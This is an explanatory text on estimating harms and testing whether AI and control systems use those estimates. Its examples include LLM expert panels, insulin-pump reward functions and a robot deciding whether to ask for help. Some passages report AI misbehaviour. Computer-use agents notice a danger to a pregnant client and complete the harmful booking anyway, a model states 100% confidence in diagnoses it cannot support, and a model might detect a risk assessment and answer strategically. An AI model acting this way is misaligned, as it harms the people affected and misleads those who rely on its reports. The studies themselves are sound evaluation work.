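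Some harms don't even have a similar past event to check an estimate against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts about estimating catastrophic risks from AI. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but these AI catastrophes haven't happened, and the estimates are made in order to prevent them. The paper suggests testing parts of an estimate instead. For example, an experiment can measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers with one task, but not the damage from a worldwide attack. The builder of the monitor could similarly test the strength of the vessel's steel and the speed of its relief valve. Even if both tests went well, the estimate of the harm from an explosion would remain untested.

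Value judgments can't be scored. If a manager says preventing a broken arm is worth 40 hours of lost production and a worker says 80, no later event will show who was right. The builder could ask both to predict the average answer in a survey of the workforce, but that would test their knowledge of other people's values, not the merit of their own.

Performance weights can also accidentally give one person's values more influence. Suppose the engineers report total severity, with injuries already converted into money. The engineer who does best on questions about repair bills then largely determines how much an injury matters. To prevent this, the builder should apply performance weights to estimates in natural units and take the trade-off weights from another source.

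### Language models as panelists

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models in place of the experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave one model five *personas*, which are descriptions of experts to imitate, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The model gives estimates and reasons as each persona in the usual Delphi rounds, and also acts as mediator.

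Lorenz and Fritz first tested the estimates on questions with known answers, taken from three published benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's result and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. For the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results.

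When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of this accuracy disappeared. The estimates therefore relied on what the models had learned about the agents, and a panel asked about an obscure valve might do much worse. The test used only one round, so it doesn't show whether the discussion helps. The panelists' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Like human experts, the models were better at estimating values than at estimating how wrong they might be.

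The researchers then repeated three studies of human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated an attacker's chance of developing malware with help from AI models of different abilities. Their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since at least one of the human panels must have been quite inaccurate.

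In a second study, about ransomware, the models' estimates of the ransom were far below the human ones. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. Most of the personas had multiplied the two figures, although the question was about the amount when a victim pays. An engineer who lowers $S$ because faults are rare makes the same error. After the researchers reworded the ambiguous question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Rerunning a human panel would have taken far longer.

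The third study concerned sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. Under strong warming, both models estimated about 65 millimetres of rise by 2050, roughly half the human experts' estimate of 120. For 2300, one model's estimate was 2.6 times the other's. In all three studies, the models' estimates were nearest to the human experts' on questions close to known data and furthest from them on distant or open-ended questions, as questions about catastrophic harms usually are.

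### Rating car hazards

Language models did much worse at a task closer to the monitor's. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 hazard assessments from car makers' engineering projects. All concern a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, in different traffic, weather and road conditions. Nine models had to describe the danger and rate its severity, exposure and controllability, which determine the safety class under ISO 26262, the car-safety standard.

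The models usually identified who was at risk but often chose the wrong class. The best model scored 0.261 on macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common classes equal weight. A small set of fixed rules, such as rating severity by the difference in speed, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions.

Many of the errors came from controllability ratings. In one case, a car was slowing down as a pedestrian or cyclist crossed 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought a driver could easily avoid a collision and chose class B. A model produced the same severity and exposure ratings but rated the situation as hard to control, which led to class D, the strictest.

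Asking the models to reason step by step made the most dangerous kind of error more common. The share of hazards in classes A to C that they wrongly classified as needing only ordinary quality management rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Step-by-step reasoning did improve their estimates of the fault-tolerant time interval. A builder who uses a model to screen hazards should still have an engineer check the ones it screens out.

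This test scored the models against engineers' ratings, not real accidents. Two reviewers agreed with each other about 90% of the time, but they were checking existing ratings, which is easier than producing them. The models also worked alone, without a panel. Still, the results show that a model can predict benchmark scores well but judge poorly whether a driver could avoid a crash.

### Reservations about simulated experts

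Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were wary of simulated experts, but there was also strong interest in testing them. According to the report, a model's estimates reflect its training data and can be biased towards well-documented situations. Studies have shown that the estimates can be consistent and plausible, but have not yet shown that they are accurate in absolute terms.

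The report also raises a circularity problem, because the models would be estimating risks from systems like themselves. A more capable model might detect that it is taking part in a risk assessment and answer strategically. This matters more for an AI agent whose permissions depend on the answer than for a cooling valve. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more than an equally accurate model. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining the models' estimates with human oversight rather than ruling the models out.

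### Many runs of one model

Running the same model 100 times is less informative than asking 100 independent experts, because errors shared across runs don't cancel out. If the runs' errors have a correlation of 0.8, 100 runs are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 3.3. Repeated runs show how consistent a model is, but they can't reveal an error it makes every time.

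Nobody has measured this correlation for harm estimates, but the ransomware study gives some indirect evidence. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion, the personas differed by only 0.5 points but the models still differed by 4.4, so at least one model was still wrong by more than the personas' agreement suggested. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from the disagreement between models. Even different models may share errors, as the study of financial agents found.

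A model can answer the same seed questions as the engineers, provided that the answers weren't in its training data. Questions about future events or unpublished plant records are safest. All runs of one model should together count as one panelist. If a builder adds 20 runs of a model to a panel of five engineers and weights all 25 answers equally, the model gets 80% of the weight. Averaging the runs first reduces the model's share to one-sixth.

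## Following the estimates through systems that plan, learn or take instructions

The monitor discussed so far makes one decision per alarm, by comparing the probability of a fault with its threshold. Other systems, such as an insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes, make thousands of decisions in a row, and each decision changes the situation for the next. In some of these systems, a program learns to maximise a score calculated using the experts' numbers. In others, the numbers appear in written instructions to a language model, which may not act on them.

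### How errors add up over many steps

A *reward function* is a formula that scores every step a system takes. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and the system looks for the one with the highest expected total score. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

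Suppose experts supplied the rewards, and each one is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. The total for any policy is then wrong by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $V$ be a policy's true total, $\hat V$ its total under the experts' rewards, $\pi^*$ the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one the system chooses. Then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \left(\hat V(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\right) - \left(\hat V(\hat\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\right) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

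The last step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest total under the experts' rewards. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the system can lose up to 20 units, compared with 0.2 for a single decision.

A loss close to this limit is possible. Suppose an industrial process can run fast or slowly, and a controller chooses the speed every minute. After allowing for wear, running slowly is worth 0.59 units a minute and running fast is worth 0.40. Experts estimate 0.49 for slow and 0.50 for fast. Each estimate is off by 0.1, but the controller always runs the process fast and loses 0.19 units a minute, which adds up to a discounted total of 19.

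The loss is this large only if the errors favour the wrong option every time, so the real loss is often far smaller. If the experts had rated both speeds 0.1 too high, the controller would still have chosen correctly. If running slowly were truly worth 0.80, errors of 0.1 couldn't have reversed the choice. If the choice came up only once every 20 minutes, the total loss would be about 1 unit. However, a system that learns by trial and error doesn't correct the experts' errors with practice, because its score keeps coming from the same wrong formula.

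*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) tested how much wrong inputs matter over 600 simulated decisions. A program chose which of two medical test results to show a doctor, who learned from each case how much that test mattered. The researchers gave the program one wrong input at a time, such as how fast the doctor learned. With 10% errors, the program lost at most 1.6% of its performance on average, whichever input was wrong. With 50% errors, it lost 1.5% when the learning speed was wrong, but 19% when the error was in how the doctor would guess the result that wasn't shown.

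This shows that a long series of decisions need not magnify a small error. It is weak evidence about harm estimates, because it covers a single invented case with two tests, and none of the inputs was a harm estimate. In a real system, several inputs could also be wrong at once.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

A builder could watch what experts do and work out which reward function would explain it, instead of asking them for numbers. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and it requires an assumption about how much the experts discount the future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 away from the true one. Their distance scale runs from 0 to 1, and reward functions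 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated.

Very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour under one discount factor and different behaviour under another. Suppose a reward function adds 9,900 units when the system enters a certain state and subtracts 10,000 when it leaves one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss is worth 9,900 on entry, so the two amounts cancel and have no effect on behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.98, the loss is worth only 9,800, so the system gains 100 units each time it visits the state, which could outweigh every real harm in the function.

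This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that large distortions are typical. Skalse and Abate also mention an earlier experiment in which better models of human behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward.

The proof and the experiment by Guan and colleagues are compatible because one concerns how the numbers affect behaviour and the other concerns what can be inferred about the numbers from behaviour. When many sets of numbers lead to the same behaviour, an error in the numbers often does little harm, but observing the behaviour also reveals little about them. For example, watching when an operator stops the process reveals only the ratio of $C$ to $B$, not the size of either. If the damage also builds up over time, an operator who stops early may consider the harm severe or may discount the future less.

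### Low against high blood sugar

Automatic insulin dosing is a good case for following harm estimates through a learning system, because researchers have published the reward functions and tested them on virtual patients. People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. A pump can supply it, with doses based on readings from a sensor under the skin. The usual target range for blood sugar is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

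Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can kill quickly. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and heart over years. *Development of a three-dimensional scoring model* (Dawnbringer, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that low blood sugar causes 6% to 10% of deaths among people with type 1 diabetes, while complications of high blood sugar contribute to a life expectancy almost ten years shorter. The pump's reward function has to weigh these two dangers.

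A common choice is a risk curve from the 1990s, which Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use to evaluate insulin controllers. For a blood sugar of $G$ mg/dL, the risk is

$$r(G) = 10\left[1.509\left((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\right)\right]^2.$$

The risk is zero at a blood sugar of about 112 mg/dL. It rises much faster below that level than above it, so a blood sugar of 50 is about as risky as one of 250. That equivalence is a trade-off weight between low and high blood sugar, although it isn't labeled as one in the formula.

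The *Glycemia Risk Index* is a newer measure with weights that came from clinicians. Williams, Rand and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* that 330 experienced clinicians ranked two-week records from 225 adults who took insulin. Researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the rankings:

$$\text{GRI} = 3.0\,VL + 2.4\,L + 1.6\,VH + 0.8\,H$$

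Here $VL$ is the percentage of time below 54 mg/dL, $L$ the percentage from 54 to 69, $H$ the percentage from 181 to 250, and $VH$ the percentage above 250. Higher scores are worse.

| Blood sugar (mg/dL) | Risk on the curve | Points in the index per 1% of time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 3.0 |
| 65 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| 112 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 34.0 | 1.6 |

The two measures can rank the same outcomes in opposite orders. On the curve, an hour at 200 is slightly worse than an hour at 65, but in the index the hour at 65 is three times as bad as the hour at 200. A pump that had to accept one of these hours would choose differently depending on which measure its builder put in the reward function.

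Nobody fitted the index to patients' later outcomes, so it reflects what clinicians find alarming, which may not match the harm. Williams and colleagues say that further studies need to establish how well the index predicts long-term complications, and that it doesn't distinguish day from night.

A pump that minimised the index could also make trades that many doctors would reject. Suppose a patient spends 1% of the time below 54, 3% from 54 to 69, 20% from 181 to 250 and 5% above 250. The index is 34.2. A more aggressive setting cuts the time spent between 181 and 250 to 10% but raises the time below 54 to 3%, about half an hour more a day. The index improves to 32.2, although the usual clinical target is to keep time below 54 under 1%.

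### How far clinicians agree

Dawnbringer and colleagues showed five diabetes specialists 30 one-day records and asked which of three problems was most alarming in each: low blood sugar, high blood sugar or large swings. The specialists agreed 72% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because Fleiss' kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.29. Kappa was 0.38 when they judged two-week records with summary statistics. The study excluded records in which two of the problems scored almost the same, so agreement on ordinary records could be lower.

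The specialists agreed much better when they compared two days for the same problem, with a kappa of 0.61. They also agreed well on which of two patients had the more alarming fortnight overall, with a kappa of 0.76 when they had the summary statistics and 0.61 when they didn't. So specialists can agree that one patient is worse off than another without agreeing on which danger matters most.

This is partly reassuring about the Glycemia Risk Index, because its developers asked clinicians to rank whole records, and the specialists agreed fairly well on that kind of question. But if one record is worse than another in every respect, ranking it lower gives no information about the weights. The weights depend on comparisons in which one danger is greater and the other smaller, and the same trade-off arises whenever a pump might deliver a larger dose.

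Dawnbringer and colleagues had to choose a weight themselves when they built their score for a two-week period. Averaging low blood sugar over all 14 days made the score respond mainly to highs, while using only the worst day made it respond mainly to lows. They chose the worst seven days because the score then correlated about equally with time spent severely high and severely low. This choice, though based on correlations, sets how much one danger counts against the other.

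### Four reward schemes for one virtual patient

*Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the choice of reward function can matter. The researchers trained a controller by trial and error on a simulated average adult. The controller could deliver insulin or glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, and received a reward every five minutes based on the next blood sugar reading. The researchers tried four reward functions and measured time in range, the share of time blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

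| Blood sugar (mg/dL) | Scheme 1 | Scheme 2 | Scheme 3 | Scheme 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 30 | −10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 50 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.8 |
| 70 to 90 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 90 to 140 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 140 to 180 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 200 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.58 | −0.5 |
| 250 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.79 | −0.75 |
| above 300 | −10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Time in range** | **75%** | **88%** | **86%** | **93%** |

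The fourth scheme may have done better partly because it was easier to train, so its harm weights aren't necessarily the best. Very large penalties can make a neural network's learning erratic. To make learning more stable, Zhu and colleagues replaced the first scheme and narrowed the rewards to between −1 and 1. This also changed the priorities. The penalty for an extreme reading had been ten times as large as the reward for a good one, and now the two were equal in size.

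A builder could separate the two explanations by dividing every reward in the first scheme by ten. Scaling all the rewards equally doesn't change the best policy, so if time in range still rose, training would be the cause. The four schemes don't include this comparison.

The rewards in the third and fourth schemes never differ by more than 0.1, the size of the error in the example of the fast and slow process, yet the schemes' results differ by 7 percentage points. Both schemes reward 90 to 140 most and differ little elsewhere, so some of this gap may also come from training. Zhu and colleagues report one result per scheme without a range, so chance is hard to rule out.

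Time in range also counts all time outside the range equally, so an hour at 40 lowers it exactly as much as an hour at 190. Williams and colleagues warn that it may barely change when people spend less time with low blood sugar, because they usually spend far more time high than low. The figures come from only one virtual patient. When Zhu and colleagues used the fourth scheme for ten virtual adults, with some further training for each, time in range averaged 85.6%.

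### Rewards that are hard to learn from

If time in range is the goal, the obvious reward is 1 inside the range and 0 outside. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (Beolet, Adenis and colleagues, 2023) describes how Diabeloop tried this with data from 100 users of its insulin system. The resulting controllers sometimes failed to bring blood sugar down after meals. Readings of 190 and 300 both scored 0, so the reward gave the program little information about whether it was making progress. A reward function can therefore match the builder's aim exactly and still be poorly suited to learning.

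Beolet and colleagues compared several published reward functions by checking how well each day's total reward tracked clinical measures such as time in range and time below 70. This check can rule out a bad candidate before training with little effort. It doesn't determine how to weigh low against high blood sugar, because somebody still has to decide how much each clinical measure matters.

The discount factor is a hidden timing estimate in these systems. Beolet and colleagues used 0.99, which gives the controller a horizon of about 100 steps, or roughly eight hours. They chose this because the effects of a meal or a large insulin dose can last nearly that long. Zhu and colleagues used 0.9, which gives a horizon of about 50 minutes. Low blood sugar two hours after a dose then counts only 8% as much as low blood sugar now, compared with 79% at 0.99. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99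 to 0.9 also cuts the bound for a reward error of 0.1 from 20 to 2, but only because the controller then gives little weight to most of a dose's effects.

### Newer insulin controllers

Kwon and colleagues avoid part of this problem by basing the reward on a forecast of the next two hours. Their reward function also penalises lows more heavily than highs. They trained eight kinds of controller to earn rewards while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. Each controller learned from one virtual patient, and they then tested it on nine others in the same age group with the same type of diabetes.

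For seven of the eight kinds, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on the new patients. One went from 87% to 77%, and its average risk on the curve rose from 4.1 to 5.7. The eighth kind did badly on all patients. The harm weights were the same throughout, but the new patients' bodies responded differently to insulin and food. A builder who judges a set of weights by its results on one patient, or at one plant, may be measuring how well the controller is fitted to that patient or plant.

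*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) uses the same risk curve but adds a penalty for extreme lows. The reward for each five-minute step is 1,000 at the ideal blood sugar, about 780 at 250 mg/dL, and −15,000 at 39 or below. Ignoring discounting, one reading at 39 reduces the total reward, relative to the ideal, by as much as about six hours at 250. A clinician could easily dispute that trade-off, but would first have to calculate it from the reward values.

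Sarkar first trained an ordinary controller with this reward, then trained language models to copy its doses. The better of the two models kept ten virtual adults in range 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a standard dosing method. But its rate of catastrophic failures, meaning blood sugar below 40 or above 600, was more than four times as high (1.6% compared with 0.35%). The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the standard method received information about meals. The study is also a small simulation by a single author. Even so, choosing a system by time in range alone would have favored the model despite its higher failure rate.

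The language model also learned from the doses of a controller trained with the −15,000 penalty, not from the penalty itself. Correcting the number would have no effect until Sarkar retrained both the controller and the language model.

### Telling an agent what a mistake costs

With a language model, the builder can write the harm estimates into the instructions. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested whether models take such numbers into account. In the simulation, a robot arm fails at a task, for example by dropping an object. A model that can read text and images then either picks a cause and carries out the matching repair, or asks a person one question first.

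The researchers measured all costs in units of one retry. A correct repair costs 1 and a wrong one 11, because the robot has to undo it and start again. A scripted "person" names the right cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If a question costs $C_a$, asking is the better choice when the model's own diagnosis has a chance of being right below

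$$\frac{8 - C_a}{8.5}.$$

The models could diagnose a dropped object from camera images only about a third of the time. At that accuracy, whether a model should ask a question depends on how burdensome asking would be.

| Cost of a question | Ask if the chance of being right is below | Best choice at 32% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | ask |
| 3 | 59% | ask |
| 6 | 24% | act |
| 10 | never ask | act |

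None of the six models followed this pattern. Three asked every time at every cost tested. A fourth asked in 77% to 97% of cases and a fifth in 19% to 29%. The sixth asked in 11% to 89% of cases, depending on the wording of the instructions, but its rate didn't track the cost. Pathak and Krishna describe the change in cost as fourfold, though the four prices they tested span a factor of ten.

The researchers instructed each model to ask exactly when it estimated that its chance of being right was below the threshold. This didn't help either of the two models they studied most closely. One didn't follow the rule. The other reported 100% confidence in every diagnosis of a dropped object, even when its answer was that nobody could determine the cause, so the rule rarely led it to ask.

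Irrelevant details had a large effect on the models' answers. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type the researchers tested, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of a list to the beginning reduced how often models chose it from 78–100% of cases to 0–6%.

The study also shows that an estimate of how much asking helps can be wrong. When the simulated person used the same words as the list of causes, one model chose the right repair after asking 79% of the time. This fell to 54% when the person described the failure more naturally, such as by saying that the object kept sliding out of the fingers. For a robot that is right 32% of the time by itself, the expected cost of acting without asking is 7.8. The expected cost of asking, including 3 for the question itself, rises from 6.1 to 8.6 with the more natural descriptions, so the robot should no longer ask.

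These were fairly small open models, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. The researchers also tested only 35 or 36 cases of each kind of failure, but chance is unlikely to explain why three models asked every time, whatever the price.

### Recognising a harm and causing it anyway

An agent can also recognize a harm without changing what it does. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client called Mei. According to one page, the session uses a hot tub at 40 °C. According to another, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent has to combine the two pages to detect the danger.

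The researchers created 600 such scenarios and tested 11 models, some with different amounts of reasoning. The non-proprietary general-purpose models completed the harmful booking or order in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, this fell to 1.1% to 22%. These models also completed at least 91.8% of matching safe tasks, so they could do the work.

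Little of this was due to ignorance. Agents opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of runs, and they recognised the danger when the researchers showed them the same pages and asked whether to proceed. Some noted the conflict during the task and then confirmed the booking. One model did this in more than 80% of its harmful runs.

The proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused the harm in at most 3.6% of runs. Three of the five versions tested were safe partly because they did less, completing only 24% to 66% of the safe tasks. But one OpenAI model at a low reasoning setting completed 84% of them and caused the harm in 3.6% of runs, so an agent can complete most safe tasks while rarely causing harm.

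A warning stopped agents far more often when it appeared in the user's instructions than when the same sentence appeared on a page they read during the task. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with budget limits instead of dangers, and agents often failed to act on those too. Agents therefore seem to have a general difficulty using facts from the screen, rather than being indifferent to harm.

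For the industrial monitor, this means a builder shouldn't put the estimated harm of a fault in a manual and assume that an agent with access to the manual will use the estimate. Asking the agent how much harm a fault causes isn't a sufficient check either, because it could answer "100 units" correctly and still let the process run.

### Changing the number to see what happens

A better check is to change only the estimate and see whether the system's decisions change. The builder should work out beforehand which ones ought to. If the monitor's $B$ falls from 90 to 30, its threshold rises from 10% to 25%. In a replay of alarms with fault probabilities of 5%, 15% and 40%, only the decision at 15% should change. If none changes, the estimate isn't affecting these decisions. If the monitor also stops acting at 40%, the new estimate is having too large an effect.

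The builder should also change details that should not matter, such as the order of the options or the wording of the instructions. The failing robot's models would have failed both tests, because their output changed with the layout but not with the cost. Without the second test, a builder who sees an agent's behaviour change after an edit might wrongly attribute the change to the new number.

With language models, the test needs many runs. If an agent asks for help about half the time and the builder runs it 35 times at each cost, the rates for two identical costs will typically differ by about 12 percentage points by chance. With 400 runs at each cost, the typical difference is about 3.5 points.

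A system that learns from rewards has to be retrained after each change to the harm estimates. Results can differ between training runs even with the same reward function, so the builder should train several controllers with the old estimates and several with the new ones. For an insulin pump, doubling the penalty for low glucose should reduce the time below 70 mg/dL and probably increase the time above 180 mg/dL. The builder should check these times separately, because the two changes could cancel out and leave time in range unchanged.

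Sometimes another part of the system hides the effect of a harm estimate. Diabeloop's experimental controllers stopped all insulin whenever a simple forecast predicted low blood sugar, whatever the learned policy recommended. With such a rule, a much larger penalty for low blood sugar might change very little. The builder could then spend less effort refining the penalty and more checking the forecast and its cut-off.

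A system can pass the test and still use a wrong estimate, because the test doesn't check the estimate. If a language model fails the test, Pathak and Krishna advise basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence. The model can still diagnose the fault, while a few lines of ordinary code compare its past accuracy with the threshold to decide whether to call the operator.

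## Running the sensitivity analysis

Replaying old alarms with a changed estimate shows whether a system uses the estimate. A *sensitivity analysis* uses similar changes to find which uncertain figures could change what the system should do. It usually starts with quick checks on single inputs, then moves to simulations that vary every input at once.

For the monitor, it helps to rewrite the value of stopping the process. Let $D$ be the damage that a stop prevents when the fault is real. $B$ is then $D$ minus the cost of stopping, and that cost is the same as $C$ in this example, so

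$$pB - (1-p)C = pD - C.$$

The loss from stopping appears only once now. A builder who varied $B$ and $C$ separately could raise $C$ and forget to lower $B$ by the same amount.

### One input at a time

In a *one-way analysis*, the builder moves one input across the experts' range and holds the others at their best estimates. Suppose an alarm has a 15% chance of being real, and the best estimates are 100 units for $D$ and 10 for $C$. Stopping is then worth 5 units more than letting the process run.

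| Input | Experts' range | Value of stopping across the range | Decision flips at |
|---|---|---|---|
| damage that a stop prevents | 40 to 280 | −4 to 32 | 67 |
| cost of a stop | 6 to 14 | 9 to 1 | 15 |
| chance of a fault | 12% to 18% | 2 to 8 | 10% |

Only the damage estimate can reverse the decision by itself. Analysts often show such results in a tornado diagram, a chart of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. Even the input with the longest bar may not change the decision. *Cost-effectiveness of a clinical decision support system for atrial fibrillation* evaluates software that supports the treatment of an irregular heartbeat. The yearly cost of blood-thinning drugs moved the result more than any other input, but no input pushed the software's cost above the limit of €50,000 per quality-adjusted life year.

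The ranges should come from the elicitation. *Cost-effectiveness of ramucirumab plus paclitaxel as maintenance therapy* varies costs by 25% either way and describes this as common when detailed data are lacking. For the monitor, that rule would give a damage range of 75 to 125. The decision changes at 67, which is outside that range, so the builder would wrongly conclude that the damage estimate couldn't change the decision.

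Builders who commission an elicitation may still not use its ranges. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* (Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies and four drug appraisals that had elicited survival estimates. Most used the experts' answers only as an informal check on a statistical model.

A one-way analysis can also miss combinations of errors. If only the damage differs from its best estimate, at 80 units, stopping is worth 2 units. If only the cost of a stop differs, at 14 units, stopping is worth 1 unit. If both differ, stopping loses 2 units.

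### The flip point

The last column of the table gives the *flip point* of each input, the value at which the better action changes. Finding it doesn't require a probability distribution, so the builder can do it before the elicitation and then ask the engineers a narrower question: "Could a stop prevent less than 67 units of damage?" If they all consider that impossible, the builder doesn't need a more precise figure for this alarm.

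*The Cost‐Effectiveness of an Intervention to Preserve Independence in People With Dementia* uses this approach for a treatment that doesn't exist yet. It examines what share of patients the treatment would have to keep at a lower level of dependence to be worth £570 a person. The cost per quality-adjusted life year is £31,332 at 5% and £8,509 at 7.5%, against a limit of £20,000. Interpolating puts the flip point at about 6%, so a researcher planning a trial knows how large an effect the trial has to detect.

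### Varying everything at once

In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws a value for every input from the experts' distributions, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how likely Guam kingfishers, which are extinct in the wild, were to carry diseases from zoos to a Pacific atoll.

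Seven experts answered in the four-step format for three levels of biosecurity. The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's answers, averaged the curves and drew 10,000 samples from them. The experts' answers implied that full biosecurity would reduce the risk from several pathogens by 11% to 65%, depending on the pathogen.

For the monitor, suppose $B$ is equally likely to be 30, 90 or 270, so $D$ is 40, 100 or 280. At a 10% chance of a fault, stopping is worth −6, 0 or 18 units, which averages 4, so the monitor should stop. At 8%, the values are −6.8, −2 and 12.4, which average 1.2. The monitor should still stop, even though stopping loses in two draws out of three. The share of draws that favour an action is therefore a poor guide to whether the action is right.

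That share can also depend on a value judgment. *Cost-effectiveness of combined veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and Impella support (ECPELLA)* evaluates two devices that together support circulation after a heart attack. The treatment was worth its cost in 20% of simulations when a quality-adjusted life year was valued at €50,000, and in 73% at €100,000. More medical data could narrow the spread of the simulations but wouldn't settle which value to use.

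### Splitting the variance

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain the result is, but not which input is responsible. The usual next step is to calculate *Sobol indices*, which divide the variance of the result among the inputs. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) gives the two standard formulas, written here for a result $Y$ with variance $\sigma^2$ and an input $X_i$:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big), \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})\big].$$

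The first-order index, $S_i$, measures how much the average result moves when $X_i$ changes. The total index, $S_{T_i}$, is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if one knew every input except $X_i$. It includes $X_i$'s interactions with other inputs.

Suppose the builder doubts the detector, and a stated 10% is equally likely to mean 5% or 15%. With $C$ fixed at 10, the damage alone accounts for 58% of the variance and the probability of a fault alone accounts for 27%. The other 15% comes from their interaction, because an error in the damage matters more when a fault is more likely. The total indices are 73% for the damage and 42% for the probability, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

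*Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes two uses for the indices. The analyst can use first-order indices to find the input whose true value, if learned, would reduce the output variance most. The analyst can also use the indices to find inputs that can take any value in their range without affecting the variance, and hold those inputs constant.

### Why variance is the wrong target

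The builder wants to know whether the monitor should stop the process, and large uncertainty about the value of stopping may not affect that decision. At a 50% chance of a fault, stopping is worth 10, 40 or 130 units, depending on $B$, so the monitor should stop the process in all three cases.

The *value of information* for an input measures what the builder needs. It is the expected gain from learning the input's true value before choosing an action. According to *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021), Felli and Hazen first proposed it as a sensitivity measure, for medical decisions. In the notation of Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, slightly simplified, it is

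$$V_i = \mathbb{E}_{X_i}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(u_a \mid X_i)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(u_a),$$

where $u_a$ is the value of action $a$. The first term is what the system can expect if it learns $X_i$ and then acts. The second is what it can expect if it has to act now.

At a 10% chance of a fault, the monitor stops the process, for an expected gain of 4 units. If it had the true value of $B$, it would let the process run when $B$ is 30, gaining 0 instead of −6. It would still gain 0 when $B$ is 90 and 18 when $B$ is 270, for an average of 6. Learning $B$ is therefore worth 6 − 4 = 2 units per alarm, all from avoiding a loss of 6 units a third of the time.

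The next table compares this measure with Sobol indices. The cost of a stop is also uncertain here, and equally likely to be 6, 10 or 14.

| Chance of a fault | Variance due to damage | Variance due to cost of a stop | Value of learning damage | Value of learning cost of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 91% | 9% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |

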